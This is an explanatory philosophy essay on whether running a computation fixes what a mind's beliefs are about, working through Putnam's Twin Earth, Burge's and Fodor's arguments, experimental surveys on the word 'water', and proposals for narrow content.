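# Content externalism and whether computation fixes what a mind's states are about

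## The claim that computation suffices for a mind, and the argument from duplicates

Content externalism is the view that what a person's thoughts are about depends partly on things outside that person's body, such as the substances in their surroundings, the events that led up to the thought, or the way other people use the same words. Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge made the best-known arguments for it in the 1970s. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*, it now has more followers than its rival, content internalism, which holds that what our thoughts are about depends only on our own bodies and brains.

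Many people who think about minds and machines also believe that running the right computation is enough for having a mind, whatever the machine is made of. This view doesn't obviously contradict externalism, but the two are in tension. The same program can run in different surroundings, so if what a thinker's beliefs are about depends on its surroundings, two systems could run the same computation and believe different things. Computation would then be enough for having a mind but wouldn't determine what that mind thinks about.

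### Intentional states and their contents

Beliefs, desires and perceptions are all about something. Philosophers call this feature intentionality (the word has little to do with intending). They call mental states that have it intentional states, and what such a state represents is its content. For example, the belief that Emmanuel Macron is French, which comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, represents a particular man as having a particular nationality. The belief is true if Macron is French and false if he is not, and these are its truth conditions. Desires and perceptions are not true or false, but they have similar conditions. Eating chocolate fulfils a desire to eat chocolate, and an experience as of a red sphere is accurate only if there is a red sphere in front of the perceiver.

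On this notion of content, two beliefs differ in content if one is true and the other is false, however alike they feel from the inside. Much of what follows applies this test to thinkers who are internally alike but live in different places.

### What it takes to run a computation

In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012), written in 1993, the philosopher David Chalmers defends what he calls the thesis of computational sufficiency, according to which the right kind of computational structure suffices for having a mind and a wide variety of particular mental properties. Others call much the same idea computational functionalism. It is probably the dominant view among computer scientists, according to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on how to assess whether AI systems are conscious, although it rests on several claims that one can contest separately.

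A computation in the mathematical sense is an abstract object, so the thesis needs an account of when a physical system runs one. Chalmers holds that a physical system implements a computation when the causal structure of the system mirrors the formal structure of the computation. The simplest case is a finite-state automaton, which consists of lists of internal states, inputs and outputs, and rules of the form (S, I) → (S′, O′), meaning that a system in state S, given input I, goes into state S′ and produces output O′. A turnstile, for example, has two states, locked and open, and two inputs, a coin and a push. A coin opens the turnstile if it is locked and makes no difference if it is open. A push does nothing if the turnstile is locked, but if it is open, a push lets one person through and locks it again. An assembly of springs and levers implements this automaton if we can sort its physical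 states into two groups, and its physical inputs and outputs into matching groups, so that every rule is a true causal claim about the assembly. An electronic turnstile with no springs can implement the same automaton.

Minds need a richer model, and Chalmers uses one he calls a combinatorial-state automaton. Its overall state is a list of components, [S¹, S², S³, …], each of which must correspond to a separate part of the physical system. Each component's next value depends on the whole current list and the input. Turing machines, cellular automata and neural networks all fit this format.

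Critics have long suspected that the notion of implementing a computation is empty. John Searle claimed that, under a suitable interpretation, his wall implements the Wordstar word processor. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) argues more carefully that whether a system computes something depends on an observer's choices about what counts as a state, where the system's boundary lies and how to map physical states onto computational ones, and that the physical facts alone do not settle those choices. Chalmers replies that the rules must hold reliably, including for states the system never enters. Consider an automaton with 1,000 components and ten possible values for each. It has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ overall states, and for each of them the rules pick out one successor from at least 10¹⁰⁰⁰. The odds that an arbitrary set of physical states obeys all of these rules are less than one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ raised to the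 power 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which makes it very unlikely that Searle's wall implements Wordstar. Chalmers concedes that any complex system implements many computations at once and that none of them is *the* computation it performs. This is compatible with the sufficiency thesis, which requires only that there be some computation every implementation of which has a mind.

The philosopher Frances Egan (2012) raises a different objection, arguing that the models cognitive scientists build typically don't satisfy Chalmers's notion of implementation. If she is right, his account is a poor foundation for their work, but her objection doesn't affect the claim that some computation would suffice for a mind.

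The definition does not mention what any state is about, and this is its most important feature for questions about content. Chalmers left meaning out on purpose, because a theory of implementation has to cover even Turing machines whose rules are so random that no sensible interpretation fits them. He also thinks content is too poorly understood to be the basis for a theory of computation.

### The route through causal topology, and the exception

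Chalmers connects computation to minds through what he calls causal topology, the pattern of interaction among a system's parts, regardless of what the parts are made of or how the links between them work. This pattern stays the same if we move or stretch the system, replace a neuron with a silicon chip that has the same inputs and outputs, or replace a mechanical link with an electrical one. A property that survives every change that preserves this pattern is an organisational invariant.

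Most properties are not organizational invariants, because they can change while a system's causal topology stays the same. An aeroplane on the ground can keep its causal topology, but it is no longer flying. If we gradually replaced the parts of a stomach with metal ones that interact in the same pattern, digestion would eventually stop because no food would be broken down. Chalmers's central claim is that most mental properties, unlike these, are organizational invariants.

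Chalmers argues separately that causal topology fixes two kinds of mental property. The first includes belief, learning and perception, which he takes to be defined by their causal roles. On this view, the belief that it is raining is roughly the state that rain tends to cause and that, together with a wish to stay dry, leads people to pick up umbrellas. Systems with the same causal topology have the same pattern of causes and effects among their states, so they share whatever those roles define. Conscious experience needs another argument, because having a particular feel doesn't seem to be a matter of playing a role. If experience did vary with the material, we could fit a brain with a silicon back-up for one of its circuits and change the person's experience from red to blue and back by switching between the two. The causal topology would stay the same, so the person could neither react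 to the change nor mention it. Chalmers finds this absurd and concludes that causal topology fixes experience too. Readers who don't find it absurd can still accept his argument about belief, and the questions about content depend mainly on that argument.

A combinatorial-state automaton specifies a set of parts, a range of states for each part and a pattern of interaction among them, and a causal topology consists of nothing more. So for any brain there is an automaton that captures its causal topology, and anything that implements that automaton has all of the brain's mental properties that are organisational invariants.

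The central claim includes the word "most" because Chalmers excludes every mental property that supervenes partly on the environment. One set of facts supervenes on another when there can be no difference in the first without a difference in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* uses a penny to illustrate an intrinsic property. The penny's shape supervenes on how it is internally, but its being in somebody's pocket does not, because two pennies can be exactly alike internally while only one is in a pocket. Chalmers's exclusion covers knowledge, since a system that knows a proposition is true would no longer know it if moved, unchanged, into an environment where the proposition is false. He adds that it also covers belief, on accounts that make a belief's content depend on the surroundings. For such properties, causal topology gives only the internal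 contribution. He doesn't regard this as a weakness, since a brain also provides only the internal contribution. If a person's beliefs are fixed by brain and environment together, a machine's will be fixed by computation and environment together.

He spends only a few lines on this exception. The more content depends on the environment, the more the exception covers, and some externalists, including Burge, think nearly all content does. On their view, the properties that computation does not fix include nearly every belief and desire that we identify by what it is about.

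### Wide and narrow content, and the formal picture

Content is wide if it can differ between two individuals who are exactly alike internally, and narrow if any such duplicates must share it. Most people who haven't considered the matter would probably assume that all content is narrow, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its entry on the subject. Descartes seems to have assumed this when he supposed that his perceptions and beliefs could be just as they are even if the world were nothing like them.

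The standard picture of computation, which comes from logic, shows how content and computation might separate. One rule of logic allows "P" to be written after any line of the form "P and Q". A machine can follow this rule by checking only the marks on the line, without any information about what the letters stand for, and the new line will still be true whenever the old one was. Jerry Fodor (1980), in *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology*, proposed that mental processes work the same way. They apply to representations because of their form, without regard to their truth, reference or meaning. He admitted that he could not define "form" in general and used a metaphor instead, saying that the operations respond to something like the shapes of the symbols.

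The world therefore affects a mental process only through the marks that the senses leave behind, and the process is the same whether those marks are accurate or were produced by a demon at a typewriter. Fodor's example from real research is a program by Terry Winograd that took instructions in something like English, moved simulated blocks around, and could report on what it had done. The programmer had arranged the machine's memory as it would have been if the blocks were real, and Fodor describes the result as a "mere computer which dreams that it's a robot". He concluded, as Chalmers later would but more bluntly, that a strictly computational psychology cannot study knowledge at all, because only what is true can be known, and truth is a matter of how symbols relate to the world.

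Fodor thinks computations always operate on representations, whereas Chalmers allows computations whose basic elements represent nothing, as he thinks is true of single units in many neural networks. But on both accounts we can say which computation a system runs without mentioning what its states mean, and this raises a problem for the claim that computation suffices for a mind.

### The argument from duplicates

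Fodor imagines that there are two bodies of water called Lake Erie, the one in North America and another somewhere else. We can build a pair of duplicates on this. Two people, alike in every internal respect, grew up beside the two lakes, and each now thinks "Lake Erie is full of water". Last night the second lake drained away, and neither of them has heard. The same sentence runs through both heads and the same computation handles it, but one of the beliefs is true and the other is false. By the test for difference, their contents differ. The general argument goes like this:

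1. One and the same computation can run in two different environments.
2. In some such cases, the contents of the two systems' states differ.
3. So the computation does not fix the contents.

Computation fixes contents, in the sense of step 3, if there can be no difference in content without a difference in computation. In other words, contents must supervene on computation, and a single pair of duplicates whose contents differ is enough to refute that. The argument is also modest in that it concerns only some contents. Perhaps no difference in surroundings could give the two lakeside thinkers different beliefs about whether seven is prime.

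Externalists usually argue from physical duplicates, two people with the same internal makeup in different surroundings, one of whom has a belief that the other lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* describes the classic cases this way. Extending the argument to computation requires another premise, that systems with the same internal makeup run the same computation. Given that premise, if contents supervened on computation, they would also supervene on internal makeup, which externalists deny.

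Internalism about content doesn't imply that computation fixes content. Someone could hold that all content is narrow because it depends on brain chemistry. Computation then wouldn't fix content, because a silicon system could run the same computation without the chemistry. So a defender of computation who wants to resist step 3 needs the stronger claim that contents are the same in everything that shares the causal topology, whatever its material.

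One reply is to deny step 2 and hold that the duplicates share all their contents, as Tim Crane and Gabriel Segal do. In Putnam's Twin Earth case, where a speaker's duplicate lives among lakes and rivers of a different liquid, they would say that both speakers are thinking about a broader category that covers both liquids. Others agree that the duplicates' ordinary contents differ, but think that each belief also has a second, narrow content, which the duplicates share. Chalmers remarks in passing that if there is such a thing as narrow content, computational organisation will determine it. Externalists object that nobody has given a satisfactory account of what narrow content is, or of what psychology would use it for.

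One can also deny step 1 by holding that computation is wide, so that the computation a system runs depends partly on things outside it. Vision scientists describe the visual system as estimating an object's depth from the images on the two retinas. If estimating depth is part of what defines the computation, then a system whose states had never had anything to do with depth would be running a different one, however similar its wiring. Burge, Christopher Peacocke and Michael Rescorla all defend versions of this view. It restores the tie between computation and content, but it also means that someone who hopes to make a mind by copying what is in a skull might not copy the computation.

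The remaining option is to accept step 3 and restrict the thesis, as Chalmers does when he makes his exception for the environment. In his later work, Fodor also stopped looking for narrow content. He proposed that the laws of psychology are about wide contents and that formal operations implement those laws. Both positions leave computation a large role in determining content, which externalism permits. In its careful formulation of the view, *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), by the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, holds that settling what a person's thoughts represent isn't *uniquely* a computational problem. The restricted thesis leaves unclear how wide content helps explain what people do. If formal operations already account for every movement of the body, it is hard to see what a difference between two lakes could add to the explanation.

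### Which contents, and whether any

Step 3 resembles a much stronger conclusion, that computation gives a system no contents at all. Searle argued for the stronger conclusion. He reasoned that programs are purely syntactic, that syntax does not suffice for meaning, and that minds have meaning, so running a program does not suffice for a mind. Chalmers replies that this confuses a program with its implementation. A program is a syntactic object, but its implementation is a physical system with real causes and effects inside it, like a brain. If brains get their contents from causal organisation and causal relations, then implementations can too. He grants that how either of them does so remains a substantial question.

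The argument from duplicates doesn't bear directly on that exchange. Both of the lakeside thinkers have beliefs, and the argument requires this because its second step compares the contents of those beliefs. A system running the right computation may have some beliefs in every environment, even if there is no particular belief that it has in all of them. In that case, the first half of Chalmers's thesis, that the right computation suffices for having a mind, would be true as it stands, and only the half about particular mental properties would need narrowing.

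Even if the contents of a computation vary between duplicates, concluding that there might be none takes a further premise, for example that a system running the same computation would have no contents in some environment or with some history. Fodor came close to the stronger conclusion in another way. He imagined a machine that answers baseball questions. Asked which National League pitcher had won the most games since Dizzy Dean, it prints that Robin Roberts won 28. Fodor denied that the machine had referred to Roberts. When Fodor himself has the same thought, he is thinking about Roberts, and he attributed this to how the two of them are causally situated in the world. A reader can agree with him that the machine's symbols are about nobody without comparing the machine to a duplicate.

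## The same brain states and a different liquid: Putnam's Twin Earth

The two thinkers beside the two Lake Eries have beliefs about different lakes, which is hardly surprising, since they live in different places. Hilary Putnam argued that the same thing happens with general words such as "water", which seem to mean the same wherever people use them. He published the argument in a short 1973 paper, "Meaning and Reference", and developed it in *The meaning of 'meaning'* (Putnam, 1975), where he asks readers to imagine a planet somewhere in the galaxy called Twin Earth.

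### Two planets in 1750

Twin Earth is like Earth in almost every respect, and some of the people there speak English. But the liquid in its lakes and rivers is not H₂O. It has a very long chemical formula, which Putnam abbreviates to XYZ. At normal temperatures and pressures nobody could tell it from water, and English speakers on Twin Earth call it "water". Visitors from Earth would assume at first that the word meant the same on both planets. After analysing the liquid, they would report that on Twin Earth "water" means XYZ, and visitors from Twin Earth would likewise report that on Earth it means H₂O. Putnam thinks both reports would be correct and that there is no water on Twin Earth.

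He then moves the story back to about 1750, some fifty years before scientists on either planet would discover the difference between the two liquids. Oscar is a typical English speaker on Earth and Twin Oscar is his counterpart (Putnam calls them Oscar₁ and Oscar₂). We may suppose they are exact duplicates in appearance, feelings, thoughts and interior monologue. The liquids differ only in composition, and neither man could tell them apart by looking at them, drinking them or washing in them. Putnam holds that Oscar's word "water" was nevertheless true only of H₂O in 1750, just as in 1950, and that Twin Oscar's was true only of XYZ. If both had pointed at the same glass of XYZ and said "That's water", Oscar would have said something false and Twin Oscar something true.

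### Two assumptions about meaning

Putnam's target was a pair of assumptions that he found throughout the theory of meaning, including the work of the logician Gottlob Frege. They use a distinction between a term's extension, which is the set of things it is true of, and its intension, which is roughly the concept that goes with it. If every creature with a heart also has a kidney, then "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" have the same extension, but they plainly have different intensions. The assumptions are:

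- Knowing what a term means is just a matter of being in a certain psychological state.
- A term's intension determines its extension, so terms with the same intension are true of the same things.

Putnam adds that philosophers usually understood psychological states in a restricted way, as states that require the existence of nothing except the person who has them. He calls this restriction methodological solipsism, a phrase Fodor later used in the title of his own paper. The restriction excludes many ordinary psychological states. In the usual sense, someone can be jealous of a rival only if the rival exists, so a methodological solipsist has to redefine jealousy to allow people to be jealous of their own hallucinations.

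If psychological states are restricted in this way, the two assumptions imply that speakers in the same psychological state understand a term in the same way, and so that the term is true of the same things for both. Oscar and Twin Oscar are a counterexample, so at least one of the assumptions is false. Putnam's slogan was that "'meanings' just ain't in the head!" According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he gives up the assumption about psychological states and keeps a modified form of the claim that meaning determines extension.

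The case alone doesn't force that choice. We could say that the two Oscars mean the same thing by "water" and that this meaning picks out different liquids on different planets. Putnam's own theory rules this out because it makes a word's extension one component of its meaning. Jacquette (2016), in *Thoughts on Twin Earth*, calls this assumption the weak point of the thought experiment, since Putnam doesn't argue for it. The choice makes little difference to the question of what computation fixes, because a difference in extension is enough to make one man's sentence true and the other's false.

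### How a sample fixes what a word refers to

Putnam also needs to explain how a word could have been true only of H₂O when nobody had heard of hydrogen. Suppose someone points to a glass of water and says "this liquid is called water". According to Putnam, the speaker assumes that it is the same liquid as most of what he and others in his community have called "water" on other occasions. If the glass turns out to contain gin, he doesn't intend his definition to stand. But if it contains the usual stuff, something counts as water if and only if it is the same liquid as what is in the glass.

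Whether two samples are the same liquid is a theoretical question that can take any amount of scientific work to answer, and later work can overturn the answer. So people can use a word competently for centuries before they can check whether they are applying it correctly. An Englishman in 1750 might well have called a bucket of XYZ "water". On Putnam's account, he would have been wrong to think it was the same liquid as the contents of Lake Michigan, and by 1850 his successors would have known that the two liquids were different.

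In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that "water" kept its meaning when people learned chemistry, because scientists discovered that water was H₂O and didn't redefine the word. They consider the opposite view obviously wrong. They attribute the difference between the planets to the natural history of the word, that is, to the stuff that was around when people were using it. Many philosophers of language turned to theories of this kind after Twin Earth. In the causal-historical theory that Michael Devitt and Brian Porter describe in *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021), people fix a term's reference by naming something in its presence, reinforce it through later encounters with the same kind of thing, and pass the word on by talking to others.

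### From the word to the belief

Putnam's conclusion was about what words mean. He even told readers that they could suppose Oscar had no belief about water that Twin Oscar lacked about "water". Taken at face value, this implies that the meanings of words depend on the world outside the head but beliefs don't. This position is coherent because "water" belongs to a public language, and a public language could have features that no individual's mind settles, just as a banknote's value doesn't depend on its holder's state of mind.

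Colin McGinn (1977) and Tyler Burge, in "Other Bodies" (1982), argued that the difference extends to belief. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes roughly like this:

1. When Oscar sincerely says "water quenches thirst", he expresses a belief that is true if and only if H₂O quenches thirst.
2. When Twin Oscar says it, he expresses a belief that is true if and only if XYZ quenches thirst.
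3. Beliefs with different truth conditions have different contents.
4. So Oscar and Twin Oscar have different beliefs.

The argument relies on the idea that a sincere speaker's beliefs have the same truth conditions as the words he uses to express them. Burge supports it by asking how we would report Twin Oscar's thoughts. Neither Twin Oscar nor anyone he has talked to has ever come across water, so it is hard to see how he could have got the belief that water quenches thirst. If we did credit him with thoughts about water, we would have to say he was wrong every time he looked at a glass and thought "that's water", although nobody on his planet would correct him. Burge concludes that the twins "are in no sense duplicates in their thoughts".

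Burge also had to answer Putnam's suggestion that "water" has an unnoticed indexical component, because water is whatever is the same liquid as the stuff around *here*. Indexical words, such as "I" and "here", pick out different things depending on who uses them and where. When two people each think "I am hungry", they are thinking about different people, but in a good sense they think the same thing. If "water" worked this way, the two Oscars could share one concept that happened to pick out different liquids, and the difference between them would look much less like a difference in what they think. Burge replied that "water" doesn't behave like an indexical. If Oscar travelled to Twin Earth, his word "here" would immediately refer to a place on Twin Earth, but his word "water" would still refer to the liquid at home. Putnam later agreed that the lesson of Twin Earth applies to thoughts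 as well as words.

Brian Loar and Sarah Patterson still resist extending the argument from meaning to belief. They accept that "he believes that water quenches thirst" is true of Oscar and false of Twin Oscar, but they deny that the words after "that" capture the content psychologists need to explain what people do. On their view, the case shows that our reports of people's beliefs depend on their surroundings, but leaves open whether the beliefs themselves do.

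Externalism also faces an objection from self-knowledge. Paul Boghossian imagines someone being switched from Earth to Twin Earth without noticing. Burge allows that the traveller's thoughts would not usually change at once, but after a long enough stay they would be about XYZ, and he couldn't tell when this had happened. Boghossian argues that externalism therefore conflicts with the idea that we know what we are thinking without investigating our surroundings. Burge answers that we can know a thought without knowing the conditions that make it possible. When I think about my own thought that water quenches thirst, the reflective thought takes its content from the thought it is about, so the two can't be about different liquids. I find this convincing for present thoughts, but it doesn't help the traveller compare what he thinks now with what he thought ten years ago.

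Ordinary speakers seem to agree that reference can shift in this way. In *Folk Intuitions about Reference Change and the Causal Theory of Reference*, Koch and Wiegmann ran two experiments with variants of Twin Earth in which people constantly apply "water" or "salt" to a different kind of stuff. Participants tended to judge that the word comes to refer to the new stuff. If the same is true of thoughts, the contents of a person's beliefs can change over the years without any corresponding change in the computation.

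### Putnam's argument against his own theory of mind

In the 1960s Putnam did more than almost anyone to popularise the view that mental states are computational states, which philosophers call functionalism. In *Representation and Reality* (1988) he argued that this view is false of beliefs, and Twin Earth supplies one of his reasons. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that believing that water quenches thirst just is being in a certain computational state, C.
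2. Then anyone who is in C believes that water quenches thirst, wherever they live.
3. Oscar has this belief, so he is in C. Twin Oscar runs the same computation, so he is in C too.
4. But Twin Oscar doesn't believe that water quenches thirst.
5. So believing that water quenches thirst is not the same thing as being in C.

The argument holds whichever state C is, so it rules out every computational state of the thinker's brain. Step 4 is the conclusion McGinn and Burge reached about belief. Putnam couldn't have used this argument in 1975, because he still allowed the twins to share all their beliefs.

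In the book, Putnam also argues in the opposite direction, that people in different computational states can share a belief. A Thai speaker and an English speaker can both believe that there are a lot of cats in the neighbourhood, even if they know different things about cats and would draw different conclusions from the belief. Functionalists had started from the observation that the same mental state can occur in different materials, and Putnam claimed that it can also occur in different programs. This is a problem for anyone who identifies a belief with one computational state, but not for Chalmers, who can allow that many different computations are each enough for a mind.

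Functionalists can reply by letting computational roles extend into the world, so that part of what makes Oscar's state a belief about water is its connection with the H₂O in his lakes. Putnam considered this and objected that they would then have to define, in computational terms, when two thinkers with different theories and different surroundings mean the same thing. He thought only a program for human interpretation in general could do that. Even if he was too pessimistic, the reply gives up the claim that Oscar's program alone fixes what his beliefs are about, because copying the program wouldn't copy his lakes. Chalmers makes an exception for the environment, so he can accept Putnam's conclusion and keep the rest of his own thesis.

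### Whether the twins could be duplicates

About 60% of the human body is water. If Twin Earth has no water, Twin Oscar's body contains XYZ, so he and Oscar are not molecular duplicates. The usual fix is to use a different substance. Suppose the yellow stones that people on Twin Earth call "topaz" are all citrine, a kind of quartz, and nobody on either planet can yet tell the two minerals apart. Neither man has any topaz or citrine in his body, so they can be molecular duplicates even though their word "topaz" is true of different stones.

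An argument about computation doesn't need this repair, because it requires only that the twins have the same causal topology. Replacing the water in a brain with a liquid that plays the same causal role would preserve that topology, as would replacing a neuron with an equivalent silicon chip. This assumes that XYZ could do everything water does in a living cell, which is a strong assumption about a different compound.

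Jacquette has a more basic complaint, that Putnam's conditions are jointly incoherent. If "water" means something different on Twin Earth, then people there don't speak our language and can't have thoughts with the same sense as ours, but the story requires them to be psychologically just like us. Putnam's 1975 description is open to this objection because it gives the twins the same thoughts. We can avoid the incoherence by saying only that the twins are physically alike or run the same computation, and then asking whether their thoughts are the same.

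Jacquette also objects that Putnam infers that Oscar is thinking of H₂O from the premises that Oscar is thinking of water and that water is H₂O. Such inferences are invalid in general, since someone can think about the morning star without thinking of it as Venus. But Putnam needs only the claim that Oscar's word "water" is true of all and only the stuff that is H₂O, whatever Oscar thinks about its composition.

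### One concept that covers both liquids

Crane and Segal reply that the twins share one broader concept, because the two men would react in the same ways to any sample and nothing either had thought by 1750 excluded the other planet's liquid. Peter Unger similarly suggests that XYZ might be another kind of water. On this view, Oscar says something true when he points at a glass of XYZ and calls it "water", and the twins' beliefs have the same truth conditions.

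Eddy Zemach doubts that pointing at a sample in 1750 could have singled out H₂O, and thinks Putnam just stipulates that it did. D. H. Mellor adds that people choose their specimens to fit what they already know about a kind, so the specimens can't fix the word's use. The case of jade, which Putnam discusses, gives this some support. In the nineteenth century, chemists discovered that the stones people called "jade" were two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and we still call both jade. Perhaps English speakers would also have called both liquids "water" if XYZ had turned up in some of Earth's lakes.

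Externalists can answer that the jade case shows how much depends on the samples. People had been calling both minerals "jade", whereas no one in Oscar's community had been calling XYZ "water". Externalists can also ask what the broader concept is. If it is something like "the clear, drinkable liquid in lakes and rivers", then the twins must also share the concepts of a lake and a river, and someone could construct further Twin Earths for those.

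A harder case for the externalist is Boghossian's Dry Earth, where our duplicates are under the illusion that a clear liquid fills the lakes and runs from the taps. They have no sample, so Putnam's account doesn't explain what their word "water" means. It seems wrong to say that they have no thoughts when they complain of thirst and look for "water". But if they have a concept that no sample fixed, one might ask why Oscar and Twin Oscar couldn't share it. Segal defends a version of this argument, and externalists including Daniel Korman and James Pryor have replied to it.

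Another problem is what makes two samples the "same liquid". They can be the same in one respect and different in another, and Putnam needs chemical composition to be the respect that counts. According to *Water is not H2O*, philosophers have often assumed that the kinds we distinguish in ordinary language correspond to scientific kinds. Putnam later distanced himself from Saul Kripke's view that a substance has its underlying nature necessarily, and *Externalism without Essentialism* argues that without this view he can no longer justify his own verdict about Twin Earth. This criticism is a serious problem for Putnam's explanation, but it would refute the case only if no word in anyone's language tracked underlying composition.

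### What ordinary speakers judge

Much of the argument depends on the judgment that XYZ is not water. Philosophers have usually treated this as obvious, although in a 2009 survey of philosophers only 51.1% accepted or leaned towards externalism about mental content, while 20% favoured internalism. Several research groups have asked non-philosophers about the case.

Tobia, Newman and Knobe, in *Water is and is not H2O*, recruited 600 people online and gave each a story about a liquid, a metal or an animal on Twin Earth. In every story the thing differed in its underlying nature from the water, gold or tigers on Earth, but in half of the stories it looked and behaved the same. Participants could say that it was water (or gold, or a tiger), that it was not, or that there is a sense in which it is water but ultimately also a sense in which it is not truly water at all. The table gives the choices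 of the 391 people who answered both comprehension questions correctly.

| Story | Both, in different senses | Simply is | Simply is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water, same appearance | 54% | 21% | 25% |
| Gold, same appearance | 68% | 6% | 26% |
| Tiger, same appearance | 42% | 21% | 37% |
| Water, different appearance | 15% | 4% | 81% |
| Gold, different appearance | 19% | 11% | 69% |
| Tiger, different appearance | 25% | 0% | 75% |

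A quarter of the participants gave Putnam's verdict about the liquid that resembles water. Even fewer said that it simply is water, the answer the broader concept predicts. In a second experiment, 182 people rated the two halves of the mixed answer separately on a scale from 1 to 7. For things with the same appearance, the average rating was 4.73 for "there's a sense in which it is" and 4.39 for "there's a sense in which it is not", both only slightly above the midpoint of 4.

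Tobia and colleagues also found that context affects people's answers. Among 456 participants, those who read about a university's rule for science practicals were less willing to count the thing as a member of the kind than those who read about a town's legal restrictions. A similar story about genetically modified salmon produced the same pattern in 150 online participants and in 193 graduate students, nearly all from Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale. They think people probably apply two separate standards, one for appearance and one for underlying nature. They grant that some participants may have chosen the mixed answer to express a borderline judgment, as when someone says that a man of 5 feet 11 is in a sense tall and in a sense not.

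Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon, in *Ambiguous Reference*, defend a similar view, on which the conversation determines whether a word like "water" refers by its causal history or by a description. But *Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* (2023) reports an experiment with 600 participants and three sets of questions that did not confirm the predictions of the two-sense view. Its results were consistent with underlying nature being the only standard for applying such words. In the three experiments in *Reports from Twin Earth* (Haukioja, Nyquist and Jylkkä, 2019), participants took both appearance and underlying nature into account, and their judgments came in degrees, depending on how similar a new sample was to the familiar ones. These results are hard to reconcile, though differences in how the researchers phrased their questions may explain part of the disagreement.

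Answers also vary with education and background. *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask* (Mazzuca, Arcovito and colleagues, 2025) compared Italian chemists with laypeople in a series of experiments and found that the chemists gave more weight to chemical composition when deciding what counts as water. The paper also describes a study by Edouard Machery and colleagues in ten countries. Indian and Indonesian participants in that study were less inclined than Americans to judge a water-like substance by its composition, and participants with more education were more inclined to do so than those with less.

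It is controversial how much any of this shows about reference. Noam Chomsky regards such judgments as data about folk beliefs, with no particular role in a science of the mind. On the externalist view, as Martí describes it in *The Semantics of Natural Kind Terms*, facts that a competent speaker can't grasp may help determine what the speaker's words refer to, so a speaker can be wrong about whether a given sample is water. But the participants in these studies knew the relevant chemistry, because the stories included it, so their answers are at least some evidence of how they use the word.

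Even so, most of the findings don't undermine the argument from duplicates. If "water" has two senses, then in one of them Oscar's word is true only of H₂O and Twin Oscar's only of XYZ, and the argument needs only one such difference in content. The argument also works if judgments come in degrees. Oscar's familiar samples are H₂O and Twin Oscar's are XYZ, so a glass of XYZ would count as "water" more fully for Twin Oscar than for Oscar.

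The effect of education is more troubling. If people judge by composition partly because they have learned some chemistry, then an ordinary speaker in 1750 may have used "water" more loosely than Putnam supposes, as Zemach and Mellor suspected. Another of Putnam's cases avoids this difficulty. On Twin Earth, the pots and pans that people call "aluminum" are made of molybdenum, and only a metallurgist could tell the two metals apart. Oscar and Twin Oscar know nothing about metals and may be in the same state when they use the word, but each lives among experts who already apply it to one metal and not the other. The difference in what the twins mean therefore depends on what other speakers already know, not on a future discovery. Putnam says the same of his own use of "elm", which refers to elms even though he can't tell an elm from a beech.

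## Two people attacked by bears: the content duplicates might share

If McGinn and Burge are right, Oscar and Twin Oscar have different beliefs when each thinks "water quenches thirst". Yet both men fill a cup and drink when they are thirsty. Something they share seems to explain this, and some philosophers have argued that it is narrow content, which duplicates have in common even when their ordinary beliefs are about different things.

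An example from John Perry's *Frege on Demonstratives* (1977), with names added here, makes the idea attractive. Ana and Ben are hiking in different forests, and each thinks "a bear is about to attack me". Ana's thought is true if a bear is about to attack Ana, and Ben's is true if a bear is about to attack Ben, so their contents differ. But both roll up in a ball and keep as still as they can. If they are instead hiking together and both believe that a bear is about to attack Ana, they agree about the facts, but Ana rolls up in a ball and Ben runs for help.

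Perry explains this by separating the thought a person has from the sense through which the person has it. Ana's thought consists of Ana herself and what she thinks is about to happen to her. The sense is a procedure for getting from a context to what the words refer to. For "me", it picks out whoever is thinking, so Ana and Ben have different thoughts through the same sense. Perry proposes, in what he calls only the barest suggestion of an answer, that we use senses rather than thoughts to explain and predict what people do.

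This works for "me" because the rule is easy to state. But as Burge pointed out, "water" doesn't follow that kind of rule, since Oscar's word would still refer to H₂O if he travelled to Twin Earth. A general theory of narrow content needs something else to do for "water" what the rule does for "me".

### A function from contexts to contents

Stephen White (1982) and Jerry Fodor (1987) proposed that a narrow content is a function that gives a wide content for each context. The context includes both the thinker's present surroundings and those in which the thinker acquired the concept, which answers Burge's point about travel. The table adapts an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which someone looks at a beaker of colourless liquid and thinks "that beaker contains water".

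| Liquid in the lakes where the thinker learned "water" | Liquid in the beaker | Wide content of the thought | Is the thought true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H₂O | H₂O | The beaker contains H₂O | Yes |
| H₂O | Sulphuric acid | The beaker contains H₂O | No |
| XYZ | XYZ | The beaker contains XYZ | Yes |
| XYZ | H₂O | The beaker contains XYZ | No |

Fodor's function maps the context, in the first two columns, to the wide content in the third. Oscar and Twin Oscar share the whole function and differ only in which rows can apply to them. Ana and Ben also share a function, which maps any thinker to the content that a bear is about to attack that thinker.

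Fodor conceded that we can't put such a content into words, because any English sentence would have a wide content of its own. He had earlier described Oscar as believing, roughly, that all the potable, transparent, sailable-on kind of stuff is wet. Ernest Lepore and Barry Loewer objected that this description is as open to further Twin Earths as Crane and Segal's broader concept. Valerie Walker and Stephen Stich suggested a notation in which "[water is wet]" stands for whatever people who believe that water is wet share with their duplicates. But this gives the same narrow content to everyone with the same wide content, which is too coarse. A chemist who thinks of water as H₂O would still be thinking of H₂O on Twin Earth, where he would wrongly suppose that it filled the lakes. His function therefore differs from Oscar's, though both men believe that water is wet.

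I don't think the difficulty with words is serious, because the table describes the function without expressing it. The lack of truth conditions is a bigger problem. Suppose Lake Superior is full of XYZ, and Oscar and Twin Oscar each think "Lake Superior is full of water". Oscar's thought is false and Twin Oscar's is true, so the function they share is neither true nor false. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Stalnaker and Ned Block concluded that such functions are arguably not contents, and that narrow content of this sort is just syntax.

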